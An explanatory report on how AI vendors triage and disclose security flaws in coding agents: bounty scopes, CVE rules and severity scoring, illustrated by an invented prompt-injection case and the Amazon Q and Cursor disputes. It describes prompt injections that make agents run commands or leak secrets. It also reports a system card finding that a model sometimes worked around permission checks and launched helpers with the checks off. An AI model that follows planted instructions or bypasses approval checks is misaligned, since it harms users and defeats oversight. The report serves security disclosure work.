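# How AI vendors handle security reports about their agents: bounties, CVE identifiers for pre-release software, and partial fixes

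## How a security flaw is reported, fixed and recorded

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Cursor sell agents that write software. These agents read material written by strangers, such as web pages, code libraries and bug reports, and work with their user's permissions. A design mistake can therefore let a stranger copy the user's passwords or run programs on the user's computer. When an outsider reports such a mistake to the company, the company decides whether it counts as a vulnerability, how serious it is, what to change, what to pay and what to publish.

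Coordinated disclosure, the usual way to handle security flaws, is older than AI agents. The finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it only after a fix or an agreed period. CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, mediates between researchers and vendors. In *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, it explains that publicising a flaw before a remedy is available can help attackers more than users. But secrecy protects users only while nobody else finds the flaw, and CERT/CC concedes that no timetable is best in every case.

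### One report, from submission to public record

The following case is invented. Ines Varga, a freelance security researcher, is testing Halden's coding agent, Tern, which runs on a programmer's own machine and calls a language model on Halden's servers. Tern normally shows an approval prompt, which asks the user to confirm a command before it runs. Ines plants a sentence in the documentation of a practice project and asks Tern to summarise the project. Tern treats the sentence as an instruction and runs a command. No approval prompt appears, because the code that checks commands wrongly classifies this one as harmless.

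On day 1 she reports this through Halden's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid security reports under published rules. Many vendors hire a platform company such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd to take in reports, and the forms can be short. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form had seven fields, four of them compulsory, and the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53.

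Next, in triage, an analyst from either Halden or the platform checks whether Halden's scope rules cover this kind of problem, whether someone has already reported it, and whether the attack works when the analyst tries it. If the analyst closes the report as expected behaviour, Ines will probably get no payment and the public will probably get no notice, though Halden may still change the code. In this case the analyst reproduces the attack and accepts the report on day 9.

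Halden's security team now rates the flaw. The common scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Version 3.1 calculates a score from 0 to 10 using the answers to eight questions: whether the attacker can work over a network, how complex the attack is, what privileges the attacker needs beforehand, whether a user has to do something, whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component, and how badly confidentiality, integrity and availability suffer. Halden chooses the answers, and for Tern it could defend at least three sets. If the team answers network, low complexity, no privileges, user action needed, no spread, and high damage on all three counts, the score is 8.8. If it decides that success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, complexity becomes high and the score drops to 7.5. If it instead treats the attack as local, because Tern runs on the user's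 machine, the score is 7.8.

The engineers repair the command checker in a private copy of the code, since a public change would show attackers where to look. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* says projects should set up private patch development in advance. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes an ideal sequence in which the vendor tells the reporter what the patch will do and when it will appear, and the reporter agrees to publish on the same day. The reporter may also test the patch before its release, and the two sides exchange draft notices. Ines tests the patch on day 38. If Halden had stopped answering, she could have published alone or asked CERT/CC to step in. For cases it accepts, CERT/CC initially sets publication for 45 days after it first tries to reach the vendor.

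Halden alone sets the payment, guided by its own published terms and usually by the severity rating.

The last step is to record the flaw publicly. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a catalogue that gives each disclosed flaw one number. MITRE, an American non-profit, has run it since 1999, and according to Rijo's *CVE* (2026) it has grown from 321 entries that year to more than 300,000 now. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations that may assign identifiers within a stated scope, do most of the numbering. Halden, like many CNAs, is a vendor that numbers flaws in its own products. Such a vendor decides first whether a flaw gets a number, subject to the CVE Program's assignment rules and a dispute procedure. Halden assigns this flaw CVE-1900-40417 (the programme reserves the year 1900 for examples). The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026)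 require Halden to give Ines the number and to publish the full record within 72 hours of making the number public. CNAs sometimes miss this deadline, and MITRE's *Contacting the CVE Program* has a channel for reporting numbers that appear in an advisory before the record exists.

On day 45 Halden releases Tern 2.4.1 with a security advisory, which is a public notice that names the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. Ines publishes her own account that afternoon.

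| Step | What Ines sees | What Tern's users see |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | A ticket number | Nothing |
| Triage | "Accepted", perhaps with a line of explanation | Nothing |
| Severity rating | A score, which she can contest | Nothing until the advisory |
| Fix | A target date and an early build | An update, on day 45 |
| Payment | The amount | Usually nothing |
| CVE record | The number, before publication | The number, the affected versions and a description |
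| Advisory | A draft, then the final text | The final text, if they look for it |

For the first 44 days, Tern's users run a program that Halden knows is faulty. They depend on Halden to fix the flaw quickly and on Ines to keep it secret.

### What the CVE number does

A bank with ten thousand laptops runs a scanner instead of reading advisories one by one. The scanner lists the software and versions on each machine and compares that list with known vulnerabilities. A CVE record has to name at least one affected product and should give the fixed version, and the scanner needs both to flag an old copy of Tern. Patching tools also sort their queues by CVE number. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) also list incident response and attack tracking among the uses of CVE data.

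If Halden had repaired the checker without assigning a CVE number, programmers whose copies update automatically would still have been safe within days. But the bank keeps Tern at version 2.3.9 until its staff have tested each new release, and its scans could have missed the flaw every time. Its staff might have seen "improved command validation" in the release notes for 2.4.1 and found no reason to hurry. A missing number mainly harms organisations like this one, which are often the more careful ones.

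Scanners may miss a flaw even if it has a CVE number. Many take their data from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) builds on top of the CVE list. NIST used to try to add severity scores and product lists to every entry. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST (2026) announced in April that it would now do this promptly only for priority entries. These cover flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and, according to SecurityWeek (2026), flaws in software that federal agencies use or that the government classes as critical. A flaw in a young coding agent may fit none of these groups. Tenable's *As the NVD scales back CVE enrichment* warned that scanning programmes built on the NVD's standardised product names would suffer. Tenable sells a substitute, but the dependence it describes is real. NIST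 has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the CNA has supplied one, so the bank may well see only the score Halden chooses, whether 7.5 or 8.8.

A CVE number also doesn't prove that a flaw exists. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVE entries from a single code repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The fake entries had still reached the NVD.

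### Where agents depart from ordinary software

Ines's planted sentence is a prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads that the agent then follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The name recalls SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers prevent SQL injection by passing the visitor's text to the database separately from the commands, so that the database never executes it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote in December 2025 for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why language models have no equivalent fix. A model receives its instructions and the material it is to work on as one run of text, and predicts what comes next from all of it. Developers can mark some of the text as data and train the model to give it less weight, which lowers the odds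 of an attack succeeding. David C thinks there is a good chance that no defence will ever prevent these attacks completely.

His advice is to assume that the model can be fooled and to limit the damage with ordinary code. An approval prompt does this if code outside the model enforces it. Ines's report therefore covers two problems. Halden can repair the command checker, assign that flaw a CVE identifier and declare it fixed. But the model can still be fooled into following a stranger's instructions, and Halden may regard that as a known limitation of the technology rather than a vulnerability.

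Approval checks can also fail with no attacker present. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with that model, describes rare cases in which the model worked around broken permission checks and very rare cases in which it started helper agents with the checks switched off. These and similar workarounds occurred in attempts to finish the user's task and made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. An analyst who receives a report of a skipped approval prompt still has to determine whether faulty code, planted text or the model itself caused it.

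Prompt injections are also harder to triage because they may work on one run and fail on the next, whereas a classic software bug usually appears every time someone supplies the right input. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's test results, reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 as it browsed the web had a success rate of 80.41% without extra safeguards and 7.43% with them. The rates for the later Claude Mythos Preview were 0.68% and zero. In coding tests, attacks that adapt to the model's defences succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026).

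A low success rate reduces the risk to users but makes a flaw harder to demonstrate. If Ines's sentence works once in 20 runs on average, and each run is independent, an analyst who tries it ten times has a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of seeing nothing and may close a true report as impossible to reproduce. An attacker who gets the same sentence into a thousand Tern sessions can expect about 50 successes. Ines faces the same problem as the analyst when she tests the patch. If Halden's fix only makes the model more resistant, she needs 59 failed attacks in a row to rule out the old success rate with 95% confidence. A fix to the command checker is much easier to verify because the checker always gives the same answer for the same command.

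An agent's behaviour can also change while its version number stays the same. Tern 2.3.9 is the program on the laptop, and Halden can replace the model behind it at any time. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, followed by 5.1 and then, in November, 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns developers that the new model behaves differently from its predecessors. Behaviour can change even without a new model. Anthropic dealt with some shortcomings in Mythos 5 and Fable 5 largely by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation in its Claude app. An attack that worked in June may therefore fail in July for reasons unrelated to any report. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version and how the user reached it,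 yet most reporting forms have a dedicated field only for the model's name.

Finally, Halden can change whatever runs on its own servers for all users at once. Users don't have to install anything, but scanners have no old version to find, and Halden is under less pressure to announce the change. Ines might find that her attack has stopped working and be unable to tell whether Halden fixed the cause, added a filter for her particular wording or just switched models. The CVE catalogue has a tag for flaws in products that exist only as hosted services. Tern would not qualify because its faulty checker is on the user's laptop, and many coding agents are also split between the vendor's servers and the user's machine.

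### General availability and public preview

A product reaches general availability (GA) when its vendor declares it finished and supported for ordinary use. A public preview, which some vendors call a beta or research preview, is an earlier release that anyone may use. The vendor typically promises less support during a preview and keeps the right to change or withdraw features. The vendor also chooses the preview label and decides when to drop it.

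The preview label once suggested a small group of volunteers trying something out, but for agents it is a poor guide to how many people are exposed. A programmer can install a coding agent in a minute, often under an existing subscription, and a vendor with millions of customers can offer them a preview overnight. Vendors have reason to release early because their rivals do and because they learn how an agent fails by watching people use it on real work. They have little reason to hurry to general availability, which brings promises of stability that are hard to keep while the underlying models change every few months.

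The CVE rules advise against assigning identifiers to flaws in products that were never publicly available, but this doesn't exclude public previews. The preview label can matter more inside a company. A security team that bars preview software may leave Tern off its list of approved programs and never watch for its advisories, even if the company's programmers have been running it for months.

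## What AI vendors' published policies accept and exclude

When Ines's report reaches triage, the analyst first compares it with Halden's scope rules. Real vendors' rules vary widely, and many vendors have none. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) studied 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% gave outsiders no way to report a security flaw.

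### A survey of 264 vendors

The researchers took the companies from the market analyst Gartner's product lists for nine AI categories, including coding assistants. They left out firms that merely put a chatbot on their website. For each company, they looked for a reporting policy in security.txt files (where website owners post a security contact), on the bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, and through search engines, and then checked the company's own site. They found 168 policies and sorted the text of each into up to 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and legal protection.

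Only 48 vendors (18%) had policies that mentioned AI flaws. The researchers split the relevant passages into 422 units and coded each by theme. Two of them separately coded the same 100 units and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also traced how the 48 policies had changed up to August 2025, mostly through archived copies.

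Of all 264 companies, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 8% published only a contact address. Model providers were the least likely to lack a reporting channel: 8% had none, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms.

Piao and colleagues then grouped the vendors by how they treat AI flaws, and called 46 of them (17%) proactive. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encouraged AI reports and explained what they wanted. Another 29, including Amazon, added AI products or flaw types to their ordinary lists. The other eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, sent AI problems to a separate, unpaid channel such as a web form.

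The largest group, 115 vendors (44%), has policies that don't mention AI. Cursor is one of them. A reporter writing to one of these vendors can sometimes select a type of AI flaw from the bounty platform's menu, but still can't tell whether the vendor will accept the report.

The remaining 103 vendors (39%) are labeled "restrictive", which is misleading because 96 of them are the companies with no reporting channel. Only seven, such as Tripadvisor, refused AI reports outright.

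The policies that do mention AI flaws treat some types much more generously than others. The study counted how often policies placed each type in or out of scope:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
| Acting beyond one's authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 |
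| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (a user talking a model out of its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (a model inventing things) | 1 | 6 |

Policies that defined a flaw by the security goal it violates, as in the first two rows, put it in scope 91% of the time. Vendors that excluded a type of flaw mostly argued that the model was behaving as expected or that nobody had shown a security impact. Five said the problem could not be reproduced consistently. These numbers are small, though. Prompt injection's 71% acceptance rate comes from 14 mentions, and at most ten vendors, less than 4% of the sample, accepted it.

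The study also compared the policies with research and with real incidents. It took 1,130 incidents up to December 2024 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports, and linked about 320 of them to vendors in the sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the linked incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. The gap is real, although the 41% is probably inflated because journalists are more likely to notice a chatbot's false statements than a flaw that a vendor fixes quietly.

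Academic interests were closer to the vendors'. Of 359 papers from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024, more than half dealt with technical attacks on models, such as poisoning and extraction. Vendors were slower to act on these attacks. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor put such attacks in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The paper finds a much shorter delay for prompt injection, partly because it dates Asana's acceptance of such reports to 2020. That date looks wrong, because the paper gives March in one passage and June in another, and the term "prompt injection" only came into use in 2022.

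These findings cover vendors' written policies, which can differ from what vendors do. Cursor's policy did not mention AI flaws, but Cursor had patched one in which a prompt injection led its agent to run an attacker's code, and had published an advisory about it. A vendor with a generous policy could also reject most of the reports it receives, and the study's data would not show this. The terms of ten private, invitation-only programmes and the number of flaws vendors find through their own testing were not available to the study either.

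### Bad output and unauthorised actions

Most of the policies that address AI distinguish harmful model output from agent actions that the user never authorised. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and is usually the only person who sees the result. According to Piao and colleagues, Google gave this as a reason for excluding jailbreaks and added that fully preventing them may be "completely infeasible". In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. If the agent then sends the user's files to the attacker, the damage is the same as from an ordinary security vulnerability.

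Vendors may therefore accept or reject a prompt injection report depending on what the planted text makes the agent do. Most will close the report if the agent only writes a silly summary, but many will accept it if the agent deletes a file or reveals a password. One policy quoted in the study accepts a flaw only when the model's output "is used to change the state of a victim's account or data".

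There are good practical reasons to divide reports this way. An analyst can check whether a file left the machine, but there may be no agreed test for whether an answer was too harmful, and an engineer can rarely fix one bad answer without retraining the model or adding a filter. But a report about harmful content may go to a feedback form, where the reporter gets no payment and often no decision. OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub all apply some version of this division but ask for different evidence.

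### Current rules at OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub

OpenAI runs two programmes on Bugcrowd, and the older one covers security. Its 2024 rules excluded issues with the content of prompts and responses unless they had a "directly verifiable security impact" on a covered service. Reports of jailbreaks, hallucinations, and the model running code inside its sandbox (an isolated environment built for that purpose) went to a feedback form. Some of these terms may have changed. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, reported in November that the company was raising its rewards.

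OpenAI (2026) opened the second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, on 25 March. It accepts reports of problems that pose a real risk of abuse or harm but don't qualify as security vulnerabilities, and staff can move reports between the two programmes. Prompt injection is in scope if an attacker's text makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information. For other harmful actions by an agent, the reporter must show "plausible and material harm". Jailbreaks remain excluded, although OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological weapons information. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists the coding agent Codex and the Atlas browser among the covered products. Some AI-specific reports can now earn money, so the study's description of OpenAI is out of date.

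The new programme also requires a prompt injection to work at least 50% of the time. This excludes reports nobody can reproduce, but it also excludes attacks that are likely to succeed only over many sessions, such as one that works once in 20 runs. The announcement doesn't specify a number of runs. In a ten-run test, an attack with a true success rate of 50% has about a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times, so a short test would wrongly reject many reports that qualify.

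Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised on 7 April 2026, covers the company's general-purpose assistant in browsers, Windows, phone apps and two messaging services. To be accepted, a flaw must be of at least moderate severity and work on the latest, fully patched version. Microsoft excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker, attempts to extract the system prompt, and cases where the model only appears to run code. Reporters can send content problems through the same portal under a separate heading, "AI derived harm".

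Under Microsoft's broadest exclusion by far, a report may earn nothing if it belongs to a category for which the company is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Vendors are always working on general defences against prompt injection, so Microsoft could apply this exclusion to almost any prompt injection report. It may not do so in practice, and it says it reviews every submission individually, but a reporter can't rule it out beforehand.

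Despite its name, GitHub Copilot is a separate product, a coding assistant with its own agents and rules. As of November 2026, GitHub does not reward reports showing only that untrusted text can influence Copilot's output. It may reward reports of a prompt injection that bypasses an access rule, exposes data from another customer or repository (a project's store of code), or causes an action without the required user confirmation. The bounty excludes insecure code suggestions, which GitHub asks people to email to a safety address.

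GitHub gives unusually specific examples for agents. Its coding agent works on one assigned repository and proposes changes for a person to review. A report qualifies if the agent reaches a repository, secret or network resource outside that assignment, or if its changes enter a protected part of the code without the required review. GitHub also offers a server that connects other companies' agents to GitHub data. Some of the server's tools are labeled "read-only", but GitHub treats the label as advice to the agent, so an agent tricked into calling such a tool hasn't broken a security control. A report about the server qualifies only if the server returns data or takes an action that the user's credentials don't allow.

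GitHub's *Ineligible submissions*, as of May 2026, also excludes flaws that require local access to a system. An attack through a web page clearly doesn't require local access, but it is less clear whether the exclusion covers an attack that starts from a file already on the user's disk. GitHub sends reports about Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, a code editor, to Microsoft, which maintains that feature. Microsoft's Copilot programme does not list the editor among its covered products. Such a report might still qualify under another Microsoft programme or its standard award policy, but the reporter has to work out whether it does.

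| Programme and date | Prompt injection | Harm to be shown | Jailbreaks and bad output | Preview products | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty, 2024 | Only with a security impact | Verifiable impact on a covered service | Excluded; feedback form | Not addressed in the general rules | Until OpenAI authorises release; aim of 90 days |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Yes, if it works at least half the time | Harmful action or leak of sensitive information | Excluded; occasional private campaigns | Not addressed in the announcement | Follows the security bounty's rules |
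| Microsoft Copilot bounty, April 2026 | Only if it affects someone besides the attacker | Security impact of at least moderate severity | Excluded; separate report category | Not addressed | Set by Microsoft's separate disclosure terms |
| GitHub Copilot rules, November 2026 | Only with concrete security impact | Crossed access boundary, exposed data or skipped confirmation | Off-topic chat excluded; insecure code goes to a safety address | Public features covered; features not yet public excluded | No disclosure until the fix is public (May 2026 rules) |

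Only GitHub's rules come close to addressing previews. They include newly launched features but exclude "prototype features" that the public can't yet use. A public preview should be covered because anyone can use it, but a feature GitHub is testing with a few invited customers probably isn't.

### Confidentiality

OpenAI's 2024 rules restrict reporters the most. Reporters must keep the details secret until OpenAI's security team authorises their release, which it aims to do within 90 days of receiving the report. That is twice as long as CERT/CC's initial 45 days. The rules don't give reporters the right to publish if OpenAI misses its target.

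OpenAI also requires reports to be unconditional. It offers safe harbour, a promise of legal protection for good-faith research, but withdraws it from anyone who uses threats to get a response. A reporter who announces a publication date in advance can't be sure whether OpenAI will treat that as a threat. In its later, gentler policy on CVE identifiers, OpenAI (2025) asks reporters not to publicise a flaw while it works on a fix, and commits to coordinating a disclosure timeline with them afterwards.

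In its *Rules of Engagement*, as of May 2026, GitHub asks reporters to wait until a fix is publicly available before they publish, and promises not to limit what they write after that. GitHub sometimes pays a reporter before it has patched the flaw, and may then ask them to hold back an article. It also offers safe harbour.

These terms assume that the vendor accepts the report and fixes something. If GitHub closes a report as expected behaviour, no fix is coming, and GitHub's general permission to publish presumably applies. OpenAI's 2024 wording covers "vulnerability details", which makes it less clear whether a reporter still needs permission to publish a finding that OpenAI has declined to call a vulnerability.

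### Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Cursor

Piao and colleagues describe these four vendors' policies as of August 2025. Anthropic invited reports about model safety in Claude and had extended its bounty to the safeguards meant to stop jailbreaks. OpenAI had argued in 2024 that such problems don't suit a bounty because nobody can fix them one at a time. Anthropic's approach assumes that outsiders can help improve the safeguards even if no single report leads to a complete fix.

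Google excluded most jailbreaks from its security programme but ran a separate one for abuse risks, on the grounds that these are "often inherent to product features". The study takes its title from that phrase. Amazon listed AI flaws alongside ordinary ones but treated hallucinations as a matter of responsible use with "no clear application security impact". The study counts each company once, so it doesn't separate AWS's terms from the rest of Amazon's. Cursor's policy had no AI rules, so its patch record was the best guide to what it would accept.

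The paper doesn't give any of the four vendors' rules on previews or confidentiality, or identify which of them accepted prompt injection. Some of what it reports has probably changed, because more than 15 companies in the sample revised their AI rules in the first eight months of 2025.

Vendors have since begun to limit how many reports they take. Google temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source reward programme in October, after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). In July, GitHub split its bounty into public and invitation-only tiers, with better pay and faster answers for invited researchers (GitHub, 2026). In the public tier, a researcher without a track record gets at most four initial submissions. This limit seems reasonable given the surge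 in reports, but a newcomer may use up one of the four finding out what an unclear scope rule means.

### Cases the rules leave open

If Tern were a GitHub product, Ines's report would appear eligible under GitHub's November 2026 rules for Copilot, because a command ran without the required confirmation.

In a May 2026 article, by contrast, GitHub argued that security is a "shared responsibility" and that users must judge which content to trust. GitHub generally sees no bypass of its controls when a victim has to seek out the attacker's material, for example by "asking an AI tool to analyze untrusted code". Ines's attack fits that description too, since it starts with a request to summarise a project.

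The argument works well for someone who downloads and runs a stranger's program, since GitHub hosts more than 600 million repositories and can't vouch for them all. It is much weaker for someone who only asks for a summary, since people often do that to decide whether to trust a project. The Copilot rules call whatever the coding agent reads "untrusted input", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the user has already chosen to trust it. Those rules are newer and more specific than the article, so Ines would probably win, but GitHub hasn't said which takes precedence.

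Some reports about GitHub's coding agent are harder to judge, because an analyst could defend either accepting or rejecting them. Suppose a maintainer of a public project assigns the agent an issue (a description of a bug or task) written by a stranger, and the stranger's text leads the agent to copy one of the project's own passwords into its proposed change. The report fails under GitHub's rules for the coding agent, because the agent stayed inside its assigned repository and the change is still waiting for approval. But anyone can read the proposed change as soon as the agent posts it, so the password leaks before the review. The report might still qualify under the general rule on prompt injection, since GitHub introduces its list of qualifying harms with "such as" and a leaked password is a concrete harm.

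## Disputes over whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability

A vendor's scope rules determine which reports earn money, but not whether a reported flaw is a vulnerability. A vendor can refuse a reward and still fix the flaw, give it a CVE identifier and warn users. The CVE Program has its own test for what counts as a vulnerability, which CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) have to apply before they assign an identifier. This test offers a common standard for judging vendors' reasons for rejecting reports.

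### The CVE Program's test

Section 4.1 of the CVE Program's operational rules uses the programme glossary's definition of a vulnerability, which has two parts. The first covers any weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Only a semicolon separates the two, so a CNA could read them as alternatives or as two descriptions of the same thing. The leaked password satisfies both, because a secret became public and no project owner would agree to an agent publishing it.

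An explicit policy is one the vendor has stated. If Halden tells users that Tern asks before it runs a command, Ines's report of a command that ran without an approval prompt describes a violation. Implicit policies are harder to identify. Most programmers assume they can open and read a stranger's project without running anything in it, though the maker of their editor may never have promised this. The CVE Program leaves such cases to the CNA's judgement.

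Further rules narrow or widen the definition. "Must" marks an obligation, "should" a recommendation and "may" a free choice.

| Rule | Instruction to CNAs |
|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | Should accept a vendor's own finding that a vulnerability exists |
| 4.1.2 | Should not count behaviour that has no security impact |
| 4.1.3.2 | Should count default settings whose security behaviour is surprising or poorly documented |
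| 4.1.3.3 | Should count default settings that allow direct exploitation |
| 4.1.3.4 | May leave out defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known |
| 4.1.3.5 | Should not count well-documented or commonly understood changes that an authorised user makes to the defaults |
| 4.1.6 | Should not count ways round a detection or protection technique that is imperfect by nature, with exceptions |
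| 4.1.7 | Must not count general-purpose malicious code |
| 4.4.3 | Should assign an identifier if the answer is still unclear after a reasonable effort |

Under rule 4.1.1, other CNAs should accept Halden's finding that a flaw exists. No matching rule covers a finding by Halden that a flaw does not exist, and anyone may dispute such a finding.

The rules on defaults matter for agents because a default often determines which commands run without an approval prompt. The CVE Program expects disagreement about defaults and tells CNAs to consider the product's documentation, general knowledge and common uses of the product. If a vendor changes a default to address a vulnerability, other CNAs should accept that the vulnerability existed.

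Rule 4.1.6 protects vendors from a different kind of report. Suppose Halden runs a filter that looks for planted instructions in web pages. Such filters always miss some, so under the rule, a new wording that gets past the filter shouldn't receive a CVE identifier. The rule's exceptions include detection techniques that are fundamentally ineffective and specific vulnerabilities in a vendor's implementation. Halden could argue that Tern's command checker is also an imperfect detector, but it would probably lose, because the checker contains a particular mistake that an engineer can correct.

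The current version of the rules took effect on 25 August 2026. AWS and Cursor had already taken their positions in the disputes below, so the rules can be used to assess their reasoning, but not to show that either company broke a rule at the time.

### Approval by the user: Amazon Q Developer

Coding tools have to run code their makers never saw, because testing a project means executing it. The vendor doesn't know why a user opened a project or whether the user knows its author. At some point the vendor has to accept the user's approval, and a user who later regrets approving a command has not found a vulnerability. An agent that asked about every step would also train users to approve requests without reading them.

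How far this defence applies depends on what the user agreed to. In the summer of 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported several flaws in Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant. An attacker could plant text that made the assistant run commands on the programmer's machine or send out secrets through DNS lookups, and could write that text in characters that people can't see.

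AWS had no public bug bounty, so on 5 July Rehberger reported the flaw to an address on the extension's GitHub page, as he recounts in Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*. AWS asked him to resubmit through its disclosure programme on HackerOne. That programme didn't yet cover Amazon's AI products, and adding them took a few more days.

AWS then required the assistant to ask for confirmation before running certain file-search and text commands, starting on 17 July, and two network commands, starting on 29 July. AWS told Rehberger that the invisible-text flaw was resolved as of 8 August and that it would not issue a public advisory or a CVE identifier.

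In Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*, Rehberger pointed out that the command-running flaw had the same impact as CVE-2025-53773, which Microsoft had fixed in GitHub Copilot. In a second post there, he rated the leak of secrets as high severity and wrote that he couldn't tell which version contained the fix. He said a million users needed to hear about it.

AWS eventually published a bulletin on 7 October, 82 days after the first fix. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) gives the fixed versions and their dates, classes the matter as "Important (requires attention)" and thanks Embrace The Red and two other reporters, but lists no CVE identifier. It calls the findings "issues", which is weak evidence of whether AWS considers them vulnerabilities, since AWS uses the same word for flaws that have CVE numbers.

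AWS comes closer to making an argument when its bulletin lists the conditions for each attack. According to AWS, the command-running attack needs an open chat session and "intentional access to a malicious file". But a programmer who asks an assistant to search a file has agreed to a search and usually doesn't know the file is malicious. For the leak, AWS writes in a single sentence that the developer must accept a suggestion containing the network command and that the command could send data out without confirmation. If accepting the suggestion had really meant approving the command, AWS would have had little reason to add a confirmation step.

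AWS handled a later flaw in the same product differently, assigning it CVE-2026-12957 in June 2026. The flaw let commands in a project's configuration files run automatically when someone opened the project. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) notes that the user first has to trust the project when prompted. AWS could have cited that requirement as a reason not to assign an identifier.

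The security company Wiz still disputed AWS's account of user consent. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that Wiz had found no separate consent step in Amazon Q for MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools. A user who trusted the folder therefore also accepted any programs it named, without being asked about them. After the fix, Amazon Q flags an untrusted server and lets the developer reject its command before it runs.

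The 2026 flaw differed in that attackers could exploit it without fooling a model. This difference probably doesn't explain AWS's change of approach, because in 2026 the company also assigned a CVE identifier to a flaw in Kiro, its other coding tool, that involved an agent writing files.

### Malicious input: Cursor

Cursor's argument resembles the shared-responsibility argument that GitHub made in May 2026. A vendor doesn't control the projects its users download or the tools they connect. If someone copies a stranger's malware onto a computer, the code editor didn't cause the problem. If software counted as vulnerable whenever a user could point it at hostile code, every compiler would always count as vulnerable. Cloud companies have long divided responsibility with their customers in this way, and even Cursor's critics accept the principle.

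Cursor made this argument about a flaw that didn't involve AI. Its Windows editor looked for Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, in several places, including the project the user had just opened. If the project contained a program with Git's name, the editor ran it without warning and with the user's full permissions, and kept running it while the project stayed open. Mindgard, an AI security company, found the flaw on 15 December 2025 and reported it the same day.

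Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* gives a full timeline of its report to Cursor. Mindgard heard nothing for a month, then asked on LinkedIn for a contact. On 15 January Cursor's head of security explained that an automated step had failed to invite Mindgard to the company's private HackerOne programme. Mindgard resubmitted the report there, and the next day it was closed as out of scope and "informative", a label for reports that need no action. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reproduced the attack, reopened the report the same day and confirmed on 20 January that Cursor had the details.

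Mindgard asked for updates in February, March and April, once by writing directly to the head of security, and got no answer. On 1 June it warned HackerOne that it intended to publish, and it did so on 14 July, 211 days after its first report.

In the same months, Cursor published an advisory for a different Git-related flaw, which the security company Novee had reported. The advisory came out on 13 February. In July, The Hacker News (2026) checked all 33 of Cursor's advisories and found none that covered Mindgard's finding. It also found a gap in Mindgard's evidence, because Mindgard had last tested the flaw on 30 April, in version 3.2.16, and Cursor had since reached version 3.11.

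Cursor's reply the next day, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), removed most of that doubt. It describes the flaw in the present tense, and its original version mentions no fix. The company said customers decide which repositories, prompts and tools to bring in, and that problems depending on malicious inputs "generally fall outside the scope" of its bounty. A spokesperson repeated the argument in The Stack's *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility*. Cursor admitted it had been slow to answer Mindgard.

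Cursor also argued that the practical risk was small because the flaw affected only Windows, and only projects that already contained a program with the right name in the top folder. It recommended Workspace Trust for customers who expect to handle hostile projects. This setting opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode, and companies can impose it on all their machines.

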